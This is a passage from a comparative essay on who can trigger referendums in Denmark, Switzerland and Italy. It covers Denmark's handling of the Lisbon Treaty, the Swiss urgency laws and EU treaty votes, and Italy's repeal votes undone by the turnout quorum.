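The Danish Justice Ministry set out its reasons in *Redegørelse for visse forfatningsretlige spørgsmål i forbindelse med Danmarks ratifikation af Lissabon-traktaten* (2007). It concluded that on energy and several other subjects, the treaty only spelled out powers the EU already had. On sport, tourism and space policy, the EU would gain no power to make rules that bind citizens directly. Danish exemptions covered some of the remaining changes. Denmark would also lose its veto over many decisions that would move from unanimity to majority voting. The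 ministry did not count this as a transfer of powers, because Denmark had already delegated the power to decide and only the voting rule would change.

Each step is defensible, but the ministry prepared its report together with the Prime Minister's Office and the Foreign Ministry, so the government that had negotiated the treaty also judged whether it needed a referendum. A government that knows which provisions fall under section 20 can also try to negotiate a treaty without them. Krunke notes that the treaty no longer contained the earlier text's new legal bases for EU laws on energy and cross-border health threats, both of which had raised questions under section 20.

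The report is dated 4 December 2007. On 5 December the ministry told the parliamentary committee that a third of the Folketing could not demand a referendum either. The ministry had concluded that section 20 did not apply, so the treaty needed only parliament's ordinary consent. Section 42 exempts that consent from a minority's demand for a referendum, although a majority can pass a special law to hold one. Agence Europe (2007) reported that Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen announced on 11 December that there would be no referendum. Parliament approved the treaty in April 2008 by 90 votes to 25. This was far short of the 150 votes that section 20 would have required, though many members were absent and the outcome was not in doubt.

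Thirty citizens sued, arguing that the treaty changed the EU's institutions so much that Denmark was in effect delegating its powers again. In the Danish Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Judgment* (2013), eleven judges unanimously rejected the claim. They held that section 20 concerns which powers Denmark delegates and to whom. Changes to how the organisation votes or divides its work matter only if they are so fundamental that it "effectively assumes a new identity". The judges found that this had not happened, because the EU was still an organisation of independent states.

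Section 20 does not mention an organisation's identity, and Krunke thinks the court set the threshold so high that it may have little practical effect. She also finds it odd that fairly technical changes such as the patent court go to the voters, while Lisbon's larger changes to how the EU makes laws did not. But the lower court had read section 20 a little more broadly and still found that Lisbon needed no referendum, so the government may well have been right about the law.

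### An outside judge, a right to sue and a rule that lasts

More troubling, the Danish government had little to prove, because Danish courts overturn a decision of parliament only if it clearly conflicts with the constitution. The dissenters in Crotty favoured a similar test. Krunke concludes that the political majority can therefore decide the electorate's role by choosing how to interpret the constitution.

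The usual justification for such judicial restraint is that voters elect parliament but not judges. Krunke finds this reasonable at first sight, but less convincing when the dispute is about voters' own rights. The next election is as weak a remedy here as it is against a French president who avoids a referendum, and few people can tell whether lawyers have read section 20 correctly. The government is also poorly placed to decide whether a referendum is required, because wrongly refusing one protects it from the voters' judgement on the treaty.

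The Danish court deferred on the condition that Danish authorities make sure the treaty does not later turn out to transfer powers they said it did not. Citizens can also sue over a particular EU law that affects them. A citizen who won such a case could stop that law from applying in Denmark, but the ruling would come too late to give voters a say on the treaty.

This review happens only if somebody can bring a case. In both countries, a lower court first held that the citizens lacked standing, and the Supreme Court overruled it. The Danish Supreme Court (1996) let ordinary citizens challenge the Maastricht Treaty because the treaty transferred powers that affected daily life in general, and in 2011 it applied similar reasoning to Lisbon. A treaty on institutions seldom injures anyone in particular, so if either Supreme Court had required claimants to show personal injury, the government's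 view that no referendum was necessary would have been final.

Timing also mattered. Crotty obtained his order before ratification, and the Irish government could not proceed until the case ended. The Danish judgment came more than three years after the Lisbon Treaty had taken effect. The Danish government had asked the court to suspend the effect of any ruling against it until it could follow section 20, and the claimants agreed. If the claimants had won, they might have got their referendum, but on a treaty under which the EU had been working for years.

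A mandatory trigger also has to remain in force under later parliaments. Britain's European Union Act 2011 required a referendum before ministers could approve most treaty changes that transferred powers to the EU. Ministers had to state whether a treaty met the conditions, and the government accepted that citizens could challenge that statement in court. As written, this guarantee was broader than Denmark's, because it covered the loss of many national vetoes and applied even when parliament was nearly unanimous.

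But it was an ordinary law, so an ordinary majority could repeal it. Parliament did so in 2018 as part of the legislation for leaving the EU, before any referendum had been held under it. The repeal was harmless, because a country that is leaving has no more powers to transfer. But a government that wanted to stay in the EU and avoid a referendum could have repealed the law in the same way, with only political embarrassment to deter it.

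A referendum rule in the constitution is not secure if parliament can amend the constitution alone. Slovenia's parliament abolished its minority trigger this way in 2013. Irish and Danish governments would need voters' approval to remove theirs. Denmark also requires two successive parliaments to pass the amendment, with an election in between, and at least 40% of all registered voters to support it. The threshold used to be 45%, and a 1939 amendment failed because the 91.9% of voters who supported it made up only 44.5% of the electorate.

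Denmark's constitution is hard to change, which protects section 20 well but makes its meaning less clear. Danes have not substantially revised the constitution since 1953, so they have had to fit every European treaty into a text written before the European Economic Community existed. Krunke observes that the harder a constitution is to change, the more its interpretation matters, and in Denmark the government and parliament do most of the interpreting.

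## Switzerland: no national vote at the government's pleasure

Unlike Denmark, Switzerland amends its constitution in most years, and every amendment goes to the voters. Citizens can also write amendments and challenge laws passed by parliament.

The government, the Federal Council, consists of seven ministers whom parliament elects for four years. They cannot call a referendum. A parliamentary majority cannot call one on an ordinary law either, and the constitution does not provide for consultative votes. In Britain in 1975, Labour's leaders used a referendum to hold their party together. Swiss leaders who wanted a vote on a law for the same reason would need somebody to collect 50,000 signatures against it.

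### Three triggers

Article 140 of the Swiss constitution (1999) requires a referendum on every constitutional amendment. It also requires one before Switzerland joins an organisation for collective security, such as NATO, or a supranational community, such as the EU.

Article 141 lets voters demand a rejective referendum, which the Swiss call an optional referendum. It applies to laws and to some treaties, including those that contain important legal rules. Any eight cantons, Switzerland's states, can also demand one, but they rarely have. Cantons first did so in 2003, against a package of tax cuts that would have reduced their revenue, and voters rejected the package the following year.

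Articles 138 and 139 provide for the popular initiative. A committee that collects enough signatures can force a vote on a constitutional amendment it has written. According to a Swiss Parliament fact sheet, these votes always take place automatically, so no authority has to agree to hold one. Citizens cannot propose an ordinary law this way, which is why the constitution has at times contained details such as a ban on absinthe.

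| | Mandatory referendum | Optional referendum | Popular initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An amendment or a certain kind of treaty | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | 100,000 voters |
| Time to collect signatures | None needed | 100 days from official publication | 18 months |
| Majority needed | Voters and cantons | Voters | Voters and cantons |
| In use since | 1848 | 1874 | 1891 |
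| Record to the end of 2025 | Voters approved about three-quarters | Voters upheld close to 60% of the challenged laws | Voters accepted 26 of more than 230 |

Under the double majority, each canton's result counts as one vote, except in six of the 26 cantons, where it counts as half. A proposal needs at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes and a majority of the votes cast nationwide. Uri, with fewer than 40,000 residents, and Zurich, with more than 1.6 million, each have one cantonal vote. No type of referendum has a quorum.

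The signature requirements are low. Switzerland has about 5.6 million voters, so less than 1% of them can force a vote on a law and less than 2% a vote on a constitutional amendment. France's requirement of one-tenth of voters would come to about 560,000 signatures in Switzerland.

The signature requirements used to be harder to meet. The 1874 constitution required 30,000 signatures for an optional referendum, according to the Swiss Parliament, and from 1891 an initiative needed 50,000. Women gained the vote in national elections in 1971, which roughly doubled the electorate, and in 1977 voters agreed to raise both requirements to their present levels.

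Women had waited so long partly because giving them the right to vote required a mandatory referendum in which only men could take part. In 1959, two-thirds of the men who voted said no. A mandatory trigger takes such a decision away from the government and gives it to the existing voters, who may have their own interest in the outcome.

The popular initiative closes the gap in Nauru's rule by letting citizens propose limits on parliament themselves. In 1918 Swiss voters approved an initiative to elect the National Council, the lower house, by proportional representation. The Radicals, who had governed since 1848, would have been very unlikely to call that vote themselves, and they lost their majority at the next election.

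### What the authorities still control

The Federal Council has some control over voting dates. It has reserved voting days for the next 20 years, according to the Swiss government's *Dates of upcoming federal popular votes and pending topics*, and must decide at least four months ahead whether to use one. This notice period prevents it from calling a snap vote to take advantage of a good week in the polls. But parliament can take up to 30 months to consider an initiative, or longer if it drafts an alternative, and the vote can come up to ten months after that. The authorities therefore have considerable freedom to decide which of two related votes comes first.

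The Federal Council also writes the booklet that voters receive with their ballot papers. The committee behind an initiative or referendum can include its own arguments, but the government presents the facts. In 2016, 50.8% of voters rejected an initiative against higher taxes on married couples. The booklet had put the number of affected two-earner couples at 80,000, and the government later corrected this to 454,000. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had annulled a national vote.

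Parliament decides whether an initiative is valid. It must invalidate one that combines unrelated subjects or violates the mandatory rules of international law, such as the ban on torture, and the initiative's committee cannot appeal to a court. This looks like a serious weakness, because an initiative is usually an attempt to have voters overrule parliament. Kley (2015) describes the initiative as originally directed against parliament, since it ended parliament's control over which amendments to propose.

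In practice parliament has been lenient. By the end of 2025 it had thrown out only four complete initiatives, the last of them in 1996. One, in 1955, called for a temporary cut in military spending, which parliament declared impossible to carry out. Members may find it embarrassing to reject a petition with 100,000 signatures, but nothing obliges a future parliament to be so restrained.

Parliament can also answer an initiative with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival amendment on the same ballot, and an indirect one is an ordinary law that takes effect if the initiative fails or its committee withdraws it. Until 1987 voters could not support both an initiative and its direct counter-proposal. This split the vote for change, so the status quo could survive even when most voters wanted to replace it. Voters can now approve both and say which they prefer if both pass.

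A win does not guarantee that the authorities will do what the initiative asked. In 2014, 50.3% of voters approved annual limits on immigration, which conflicted with Switzerland's agreement on free movement with the EU. Parliament's implementing law set no limits and instead required employers to notify job centres of vacancies in occupations with high unemployment. Opponents of this law could have challenged it by collecting another 50,000 signatures, but a victory would have removed the law without imposing limits.

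### Laws too urgent for a vote

The most serious evasion of the Swiss system began with an exception in the 1874 constitution that let parliament exempt a measure from the optional referendum by declaring it urgent, without defining urgency.

During the economic crisis of the 1930s, parliament did this more and more. For example, a 1933 decree banned new department stores and chain-store branches, which protected small shopkeepers from competition. Opponents could not force a vote on it.

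Anger at the practice led to five popular initiatives, according to Swissvotes, a database of national votes. The first, from the Communist Party, would have abolished the urgency clause but let three-quarters of parliament exempt laws "in the interest of the working people". Voters rejected it heavily in 1938.

A broader alliance of Social Democrats, trade unions and farmers' groups had more success. According to Swissvotes, the alliance gathered over 300,000 signatures in a few months for an initiative to restrict the clause. Parliament responded with a counter-proposal, which voters approved in January 1939. Urgent measures now had to be temporary and needed a majority of all members in each house. But citizens still could not demand a referendum on them.

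Just before the Second World War, parliament gave the Federal Council sweeping powers to protect the country. The optional referendum did not apply to the Federal Council's decrees, so it largely stopped working. *Erfolgreiche Initiative setzt den Dringlichkeitskompetenzen des Parlaments Grenzen* (Rielle 2010) describes emergency measures that restricted or suspended almost all constitutional rights. Parliament began to dismantle this regime in 1945 but left the government emergency powers in many areas and kept the urgency clause.

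In July 1946 the Ligue Vaudoise, a right-wing group from French-speaking Switzerland, submitted two initiatives called "Return to direct democracy". One would end the wartime regime, and the other would let citizens demand a referendum on urgent measures. Each had about 55,000 signatures.

The Federal Council put both aside. It said that earlier attempts had failed, that these were also unlikely to succeed, and that it could not say when it would deal with them. It issued its opinion on the urgency initiative in February 1948, only after pressure from parliament. It recommended rejection and offered no counter-proposal. The National Council agreed by 110 votes to 13 and the Council of States, the upper house, by 19 to 1. The upper house also rejected the idea of a counter-proposal, but by only 18 to 17.

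The main national parties, the farmers' association and the trade union federation all opposed the initiative. The Radicals argued that nobody can write rules for emergencies in advance. The farmers feared that demagogues would paralyse the government, and the unions worried that opponents of recent social reforms would use referendums to undo them. Supporters replied that the authorities had misused emergency law to help particular industries. Many regional party branches recommended a yes vote despite their national leaders' opposition.

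Voters approved the initiative on 11 September 1949. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung betreffend das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung* (1949) gives the result as 280,755 votes to 272,599, and 12½ cantons to 9½. If 4,100 yes voters had voted no, parliament would have kept its exemption. The initiative was only the seventh to succeed since 1891, and no other succeeded until 1982.

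The vote is strong evidence for letting citizens trigger votes on constitutional rules as well as on laws. Parliament could suspend the optional referendum by itself, but not the initiative. The authorities did delay this initiative for three years, but a government today would have to meet legal deadlines that did not exist in 1946.

### Emergency laws today

Parliament can still put an urgent law into force at once, and Article 165 in the constitution of the Swiss Confederation keeps the main elements of the 1949 rule. A majority of all members of each house must agree that the law cannot wait, and the law must have an end date. What happens next depends on the law:

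- If it has a basis in the constitution and will last more than a year, citizens can demand a referendum. If they do, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Otherwise it stays in force until its own end date.
- If it has no such basis and will last more than a year, a referendum is mandatory. The law lapses after a year unless voters and cantons have both approved it.

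Parliament cannot renew an urgent law that fails to win approval in a popular vote. But an urgent law that has a basis in the constitution and lasts no more than a year is not subject to a referendum.

Opponents of Switzerland's Covid-19 law used the rule to force three votes on it between 2021 and 2023, and around 60% of voters supported the law each time. The farmers' 1949 fear of paralysis seems exaggerated, because the government could act during the pandemic and still had to defend its measures in the votes.

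The Federal Council can also issue emergency ordinances to deal with serious threats, and these are still exempt from referendums. It used this power in March 2023 to arrange the rescue of Credit Suisse, a failing bank. A few weeks later, the National Council refused to approve the financial guarantees, but the government had already committed itself to them. Such ordinances are temporary, but voters could not easily reverse a bank merger.

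### The EU treaties and the double majority

In 1992, Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to some neighbouring countries. Switzerland has instead negotiated access to the market treaty by treaty. Its government signed a new package, known as Bilaterals III, in March 2026. The package would provide a way to settle disputes with the EU and commit Switzerland in principle to adopt relevant changes in EU law. It would also add agreements on electricity, food safety and health.

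Opponents could easily collect 50,000 signatures, so a referendum is almost certain if parliament approves the package. The dispute is about whether the referendum should be optional or mandatory, because a mandatory one would also require a majority of cantons.

The small, rural cantons tend to be more sceptical of the EU than the cities. In 1992 only 50.3% of voters rejected the European Economic Area, but 16 of the 23 cantonal votes went against it. *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* (Kleinschmidt, 2026) reports calculations that the new treaties would need nearly 58% of the national vote to win over enough cantons. In a survey Swissinfo covered in June 2026, 59% backed the bilateral agreements, so the choice of referendum could easily decide the result.

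The constitution does not clearly settle whether the package requires a mandatory referendum. The package would not make Switzerland a member of the EU, so it is not on the list in Article 140. However, parliament has occasionally held a mandatory referendum on other treaties because it considered them as important as a constitutional change. Année Politique Suisse's *Obligatorisches Referendum für völkerrechtliche Verträge mit Verfassungscharakter* cites the free trade agreement of 1972 and the European Economic Area as examples. Parliament did not hold one on the second package of EU treaties in 2004 because it considered that they would not profoundly change the Swiss state.

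The Federal Council wants an optional referendum on the Bilaterals III package with the EU. It argued in *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026) that the constitution provides for one and that the first two packages followed the same procedure. Fifteen of the 26 cantons and five of the seven parties in parliament also supported this option in the official consultation. The Swiss People's Party, which opposes the package, sees the choice as an attempt to help the package pass, according to Le News' *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (2025).

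Both sides prefer the rule that would help them win. The government's legal case seems stronger, because the list in Article 140 is short and the unwritten exception is vague. But the Federal Council negotiated the treaties, so it has the same conflict of interest as the Danish ministries that examined the Lisbon Treaty. The final decision at least belongs to parliament, although its members also have positions on the treaties.

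Some opponents have tried to settle the matter with a popular initiative. The Kompass initiative, led by the founders of the investment firm Partners Group, would require a double majority for treaties under which Switzerland adopts important foreign law. Its committee submitted about 140,000 signatures in August 2025, and Swissinfo's *Swiss-EU treaties* reported that more than 115,000 had already been authenticated. The Federal Council recommended rejecting it without a counter-proposal. Justice Minister Beat Jans said the initiative would create more uncertainty (Graham 2026, *Swiss government urges parliament to reject initiative opposing EU deal*).

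The Kompass initiative would have the most effect if voters decided on it before the new treaties with the European Union. On 4 March 2026 the Council of States voted 23 to 22 against a motion to require this order (roll call in *Kompass-Initiative vor den neuen Verträgen mit der Europäischen Union vors Volk bringen*, 2026). Citizens could write the proposal and force a vote on it, but the motion's defeat left the proposal's opponents free to decide when that vote would take place.

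The upper house was more sympathetic to the double majority itself. By 1 October it had added a clause for a mandatory referendum to the bill approving the treaties and backed a constitutional amendment, which would trigger such a referendum automatically, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026).

Supporters of the amendment say it would also remove a legal doubt. The 2014 immigration initiative banned treaties that conflict with its limits on immigration, and critics think the new package breaches them. The Federal Council denies this and warns that writing a treaty into the constitution would set a risky precedent. The committee that drafted the amendment excluded a referendum on the domestic laws that implement the treaties. The package would therefore face a stricter test, but voters would lose the chance to challenge parts of it, such as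 its wage rules, separately.

Two of the National Council's committees disagreed on the type of referendum. On 16 November the political institutions committee announced a vote of 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum. Two days later the foreign affairs committee backed an optional one by 15 to 10 and opposed the constitutional amendment by 16 to 8. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that the National Council set aside six days for the debate in its winter session, which runs until 18 December. The referendum could take place in 2027 at the earliest.

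Neither the government nor parliament can realistically keep the treaties away from the voters, but parliament can choose how large a majority they need. When the vote is close, that choice may matter as much as the power to trigger it. A rule naming the relevant kinds of treaty in advance would remove this choice. Kompass would create such a rule, though its sponsors clearly had a particular treaty in mind, and the Federal Council objects that its wording is unclear. Voters rejected a wider rule of this kind in 2012.

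### Forged signatures

Collecting 100,000 signatures takes a lot of work, and some committees pay firms to do part of it. In September 2024 the Tamedia newspaper group revealed that prosecutors were investigating commercial collectors over possibly thousands of forged signatures. Noémie Roten, a leader of the campaign for compulsory civic service, helped expose the problem. Her committee had hired a firm and found that many of the signatures the firm delivered were invalid.

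The Federal Chancellery, which organises national votes, had first filed a criminal complaint in 2022 without telling the public. About a dozen initiatives were involved. The Chancellery said it had no solid evidence that any initiative had reached the ballot without enough genuine signatures.

It is hard to be certain of this because of how signatures are checked. Switzerland's more than 2,000 municipalities compare the names on each sheet with their electoral registers, which catches invented people and anyone who signs twice. This check is much less likely to catch a collector who copies a real voter's details and fakes the signature, since the municipality usually has nothing to compare the handwriting with.

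Forgery of this kind can put a question on the ballot, but voters still decide the outcome. The greater danger may be that people stop trusting petitions, which would give the authorities an excuse to make petitioning harder. Forgery also hurts honest committees, which pay for signatures they cannot use.

The Chancellery tightened its monitoring and brought committees, collecting firms and municipalities together to agree on a code of conduct. Some politicians wanted to ban payment for signatures, as the canton of Neuchâtel already had for its own votes. A ban would remove the motive for most forgery, but it would also favour parties and unions, which have members who collect for free, over new groups without such volunteers.

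Online signing could deal with forgery more directly, since checking a voter's electronic identity against the register would make it very hard to sign for someone else. The Federal Council proposed limited trials in November 2024, and by June 2026 parliament had cleared the way for them, according to Swissinfo.

If signing takes a minute at home, though, 50,000 signatures may become easy to collect, and parliament may want to raise the number. Italy, which already allows online signing, faces the same question. At present, so many municipalities check signatures that the federal government would struggle to interfere with the process. A single federal platform would be more accurate, but a fault or deliberate obstruction could stop every petition in the country at once.

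### How the threat of a referendum shapes laws

Opponents have forced a vote on only about 7% of the laws that were open to an optional referendum, but the threat of a vote affects many of the others. In 1970 the political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that the optional referendum had turned Switzerland into a democracy based on negotiation, because lawmakers try to satisfy any group that could defeat a bill.

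The composition of the government supports his argument. The Radicals held every seat on the Federal Council until 1891, when they gave one to the Catholic conservatives. The conservatives had too few seats in parliament to stop the Radicals' laws, but they had defeated several of them in referendums. Since 1959, all the largest parties have normally shared power. Other causes, such as Switzerland's divisions of language and religion, probably contributed, but the timing in 1891 is hard to explain without the referendum.

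Before a bill reaches parliament, the government now sends its draft to the cantons, parties and interest groups, and their replies show which of them might collect signatures for a referendum. For the EU treaties, it consulted the cantons and the social partners (employers' associations and trade unions) before it began negotiating, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts the ‘Stabilisation and further development of Swiss–EU relations’ package* (2026).

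Swiss unions feared that the treaties would let foreign firms undercut local pay. If they had campaigned against the package alongside the Swiss People's Party, they could have defeated it. The government therefore agreed 13 protective measures with the unions, employers and cantons. The Swiss Federal Council reported that these received broad support in the consultation. The government had itself proposed a fourteenth measure, to protect employee representatives. Most respondents rejected it, but the government kept it because it considered the package unbalanced without it.

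Critics object that this system favours organised groups. A union or business association can collect 50,000 signatures in 100 days and pay for a campaign, so the government has to take its threat of a referendum seriously. Consumers, tenants without an association and people on low incomes are less able to make that threat, and foreign residents, who make up over a quarter of the population, cannot sign at all. The bargaining also takes place mostly out of public view. A law may reach parliament as a compromise that members are reluctant to change, because any change might revive the threat.

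The criticism is fair, but the same groups have influence in countries without referendums, and they did well in Switzerland when parliament suspended the referendum. Small shopkeepers got their ban on new department stores through an urgent decree that nobody could challenge. The optional referendum gives outsiders at least a chance to undo such a bargain. A loose alliance of new groups, with little support from the established parties, forced the first vote on the Covid-19 law.

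The threat of a referendum also favors the status quo, because it encourages lawmakers to drop or soften changes that somebody dislikes. This can make reform very slow. Switzerland's constitution called for maternity insurance from 1945, but voters rejected several proposals, and paid maternity leave did not begin until 2005.

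## Italy: citizens can force a vote, and a boycott can void it

Italians can demand a vote on repealing a law, or a single phrase in it, even if the law has been in force for decades. Swiss opponents of a new law, by contrast, have 100 days to collect signatures against it. But an Italian repeal takes effect only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so a law's supporters can keep it in force by not voting.

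### Article 75

Article 75 of the constitution lets 500,000 voters, or five of the 20 regional councils, force a vote on repealing all or part of a law. The Senato della Repubblica's *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (2023) excludes laws on taxes, budgets, amnesties, pardons and treaties. Citizens who collect 50,000 signatures can also send parliament a bill of their own, but parliament does not have to pass it or put it to the voters.

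The constitution took effect in 1948 but left the procedure for these votes to an ordinary law. Parliament, whose laws citizens were supposed to be able to challenge, did not pass it until 1970, which blocked the right for 22 years. The Christian Democrats, who led every government in that period, became keener on referendums when parliament was about to legalise divorce, because Catholic groups hoped voters would reverse it. In the first vote, in May 1974, turnout was 87.7%, and 59.3% voted to keep divorce.

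Two courts review each referendum request. An office of senior judges at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, checks the signatures and whether the request complies with the 1970 law. The Constitutional Court then decides whether the question is admissible. Parliament chooses only a third of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges, the president of the republic another third and the senior courts the rest, so a governing majority has less influence over the court that rules on admissibility than in France.

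Since 1978 the Constitutional Court has added requirements of its own, for instance that a question must be clear and have a single purpose. Two refusals show how much this matters:

- In 2017 it rejected a question from the CGIL union confederation on workers whom employers had dismissed unfairly. The question would have restored their right to return to their jobs and, by deleting selected words, extended it to much smaller firms than before. The court objected that this would create a new rule.
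- In January 2025 it rejected a vote on repealing a law that let regions take over more powers from the state. The court had itself struck down much of that law a few weeks earlier, and it found that voters could no longer tell what repealing the remainder would achieve.

Both objections are reasonable, since voters can only answer yes or no. But the Constitutional Court rules after promoters have collected their signatures, so they can gather half a million before learning that their question is inadmissible. In France, the Constitutional Council at least examines a bill before anyone signs for it.

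### Making law by deleting words

Italian voters can only delete legal text, but a deletion can create a rule that parliament never passed. One of the questions in June 2025 concerned citizenship. Foreign adults from outside the EU could apply after ten years of legal residence, while those adopted by an Italian could apply five years after the adoption. The question, which the Corte costituzionale quotes in full, would have removed the ten-year clause, along with the words "adopted by an Italian citizen" and "subsequent to the adoption" from the five-year clause. The remaining words would have let any foreign adult apply after five years.

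Campaigners used the same technique on the electoral system in the early 1990s. Most parties owed their seats to proportional representation and had little reason to change it. In 1991 a group led by Mario Segni, a dissident Christian Democrat, forced a vote on the rule that let people mark several names on a party's list. Local bosses could tell voters which combination of names to mark, then check for it in the count. In the referendum, 95.6% approved the deletion, which left voters with one preference each.

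The 1993 vote on the Senate had much larger effects. Most Senate seats were already tied to single constituencies, but a candidate needed 65% of the vote to win one outright. Hardly anyone reached 65%, so the parties shared nearly all the seats in proportion to their votes. Segni's group proposed deleting this requirement so that the leading candidate would win, which would move about three-quarters of the Senate to first-past-the-post. Turnout was 77.0%, and 82.7% of voters chose yes. Within months, parliament passed new electoral laws for both houses along similar lines.

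This is a strong example of citizens changing how their representatives are elected, as the Swiss did in 1918 when they introduced proportional representation. But the Swiss could write the rule they wanted, while the Italians could only delete words from the existing law and so depended on how it had been drafted. If the 1948 law had simply provided for proportional representation, they could not have changed the system by deleting a phrase.

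The technique also depends on the Constitutional Court, which requires that an electoral law still work after the deletion, so that Italy can hold an election at any time. The court refused an earlier version of the Senate question in 1991. No clear principle seems to explain why it allowed the citizenship question of 2025 but not the dismissal question of 2017, since both would have extended a rule to people it did not previously cover.

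### Why opponents stay at home

Suppose that 45% of the electorate want to repeal a law, 30% want to keep it and 25% will not vote in any case. If both camps vote, turnout is 75% and repeal wins by 60% to 40%. If the law's supporters all stay at home, turnout is 45%, short of the required majority, so the result is void and the law stands.

More generally, let *y* be the share of the electorate that would vote yes to repeal and *n* the share that would vote no.

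- If the no camp votes, repeal passes when *y* is larger than *n* and *y* + *n* is more than 50%.
- If the no camp stays at home, repeal passes only when *y* alone is more than 50%.

A complete boycott by the no camp saves the law if *y* is 50% or less, and if *y* is higher, the no camp loses whatever it does. A united no camp therefore never does worse by boycotting than by voting, even when it has more supporters than the other side.

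A partial boycott can hurt the no camp. If 40% of the electorate want repeal and 45% oppose it, but only half the opponents stay at home, turnout is 62.5% and repeal wins easily. Something like this may have happened in 1991, when the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi suggested that people go to the beach instead of voting in the referendum on preference votes. Turnout was 62.5%, and only 4.4% of the valid votes were against.

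A boycott also weakens the secrecy of the ballot. When the no side has told its supporters to stay away, anyone seen at the polling station has probably come to vote yes, so an employer in a small town could guess how an employee voted.

A quorum is usually meant to stop a small, motivated group from repealing a law that an elected parliament passed. Requiring the winning side to get votes from a minimum share of all registered voters would also do this, without rewarding abstention. Denmark sets that share at 30%, and Slovenia sets it lower. If Italian law required yes votes from 30% of the electorate, the 45% in the example would win whether or not their opponents voted.

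### The record since 1997

Italian repeal referendums began to fail regularly for lack of turnout in 1997, according to figures from the Ministero dell'Interno (2026). Italians voted on 38 repeal questions between 1974 and 1995, and only three failed for lack of turnout, all of them in 1990. Of the 39 questions between 1997 and 2025, 35 failed that way. The four exceptions were all on the ballot in June 2011.

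| Year | Proposed repeal | Turnout | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Divorce law | 87.7% | 40.7% | Rejected |
| 1993 | Part of the Senate electoral law | 77.0% | 82.7% | Approved |
| 1999 | Party-list voting for the Chamber of Deputies | 49.6% | 91.5% | Void |
| 2005 | Limits on embryo research | 25.7% | 88.0% | Void |
| 2011 | Ministers' right to put off criminal trials | 54.8% | 94.6% | Approved |
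| 2016 | Extended life of offshore drilling permits | 31.2% | 85.9% | Void |
| 2025 | Limits on reinstatement after unfair dismissal | 29.8% | 87.6% | Void |

The 2011 vote on criminal trials concerned a law that let Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, a defendant in several cases, cite his official duties as a reason not to appear in court. His government could not stop the vote or keep turnout below half. The other three questions, two on water and local services and one on nuclear power, probably helped raise turnout, because the vote came three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

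Boycotts are only one reason for the failures. Turnout at general elections fell from above 90% in the 1970s to about 64% in 2022, so a boycott now needs far fewer people to succeed. The quorum also counts citizens who live abroad, who vote less often and made up 5.5 million of the 51.4 million eligible voters in March 2026.

### June 2025

The five questions of 8 and 9 June 2025 came from two campaigns. The CGIL gathered its four million signatures for four questions on employment law. Riccardo Magi, leader of the small liberal party More Europe, promoted the fifth, on citizenship, and his campaign submitted 637,487 signatures.

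The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, supported all five, although it had led the government that passed the dismissal rules ten years earlier. The three main governing parties, Brothers of Italy, the League and Forza Italia, called on people to abstain. Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, went to her polling station but declined to take the ballot papers, so she did not count towards the turnout.

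Turnout was just under 30%, so all five results were void. On the employment questions, 87.6% voted to restore reinstatement after unfair dismissal, 86.0% to lift the cap on compensation in small firms, 87.5% to tighten the rules on temporary contracts, and 85.8% to make companies liable for more accidents among their subcontractors' workers. Only 65.3% backed the citizenship question, so evidently many people who turned out for the unions' questions disagreed with it.

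It is unclear whether the boycott was decisive. Yes votes on dismissal came to roughly a quarter of the electorate, so meeting the quorum would have required at least another fifth of the electorate to turn out and vote against. Many absent voters were probably just not interested, but the quorum makes it impossible to distinguish them from opponents who stayed home, and the governing parties could claim both groups as supporters.

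### Other ways round the vote

An Italian government can also avoid a repeal vote it dislikes by repealing the provisions itself. In 2017 the Constitutional Court admitted two other CGIL questions, one of them on vouchers that employers used to pay for casual work. The government had set the vote for 28 May, but in March it repealed the provisions by decree, which cancelled the vote. The union got what it had asked for, but a few weeks later parliament created a new scheme for casual work.

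The courts have limited this manoeuvre. Under a 1978 ruling, a replacement law cancels the vote only if it makes a real change. In 2011 the Berlusconi government withdrew its nuclear plans shortly before the referendum. Berlusconi said openly that a vote then would have ruled out nuclear power for years. The Court of Cassation applied the referendum question to the new provisions, and the vote went ahead.

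Parliament can also bring back what voters have repealed. In 1993, 90.3% voted to end public funding of political parties. By the end of the year, parliament had introduced "reimbursements" for election expenses, and it made them more generous in 1999. In 2000, 71.1% voted to repeal the reimbursements, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Voters also abolished the agriculture ministry in 1993, in a referendum requested by regional councils that wanted its powers, and parliament set up a new one the same year.

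The Constitutional Court does sometimes intervene. Two months after the 2011 votes, the government reintroduced much of the law on local services that voters had repealed. The court struck this down in 2012, but it could do so only because several regions had brought a case.

Early elections can delay a vote too. Dissolving parliament early suspends any repeal vote that has already been called, and the timetable resumes only a year after the election. The divorce vote was due in 1972, but an early election pushed it back to 1974.

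### Article 138: no quorum

Constitutional amendments follow different rules, set out in Article 138. Each house must pass an amendment twice, at least three months apart, with an absolute majority of its members the second time. If both houses reach two-thirds in the second vote, there can be no referendum. Otherwise, one-fifth of the members of either house, five regional councils or 500,000 voters have three months to request one. Without a request, the amendment takes effect.

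Article 138 therefore lets either a parliamentary minority or citizens trigger a referendum, but neither can do so when the parties agree, as under Denmark's five-sixths rule. In 2012, for example, parliament wrote a balanced-budget rule into the constitution by a majority of more than two-thirds, so citizens could not force a vote on it by collecting signatures.

In a referendum on a constitutional amendment, a majority of the valid votes decides the result, whatever the turnout. Voters approved an amendment on regional powers in 2001 with a turnout of 34.1%, which would have voided a vote to repeal an ordinary law. A quorum on amendments would let opponents block them by staying at home, and parliament could rarely change the constitution without near-consensus. This is a reason not to have one, even though it seems odd to require a higher turnout for repealing a rule on hunting than for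 changing the constitution.

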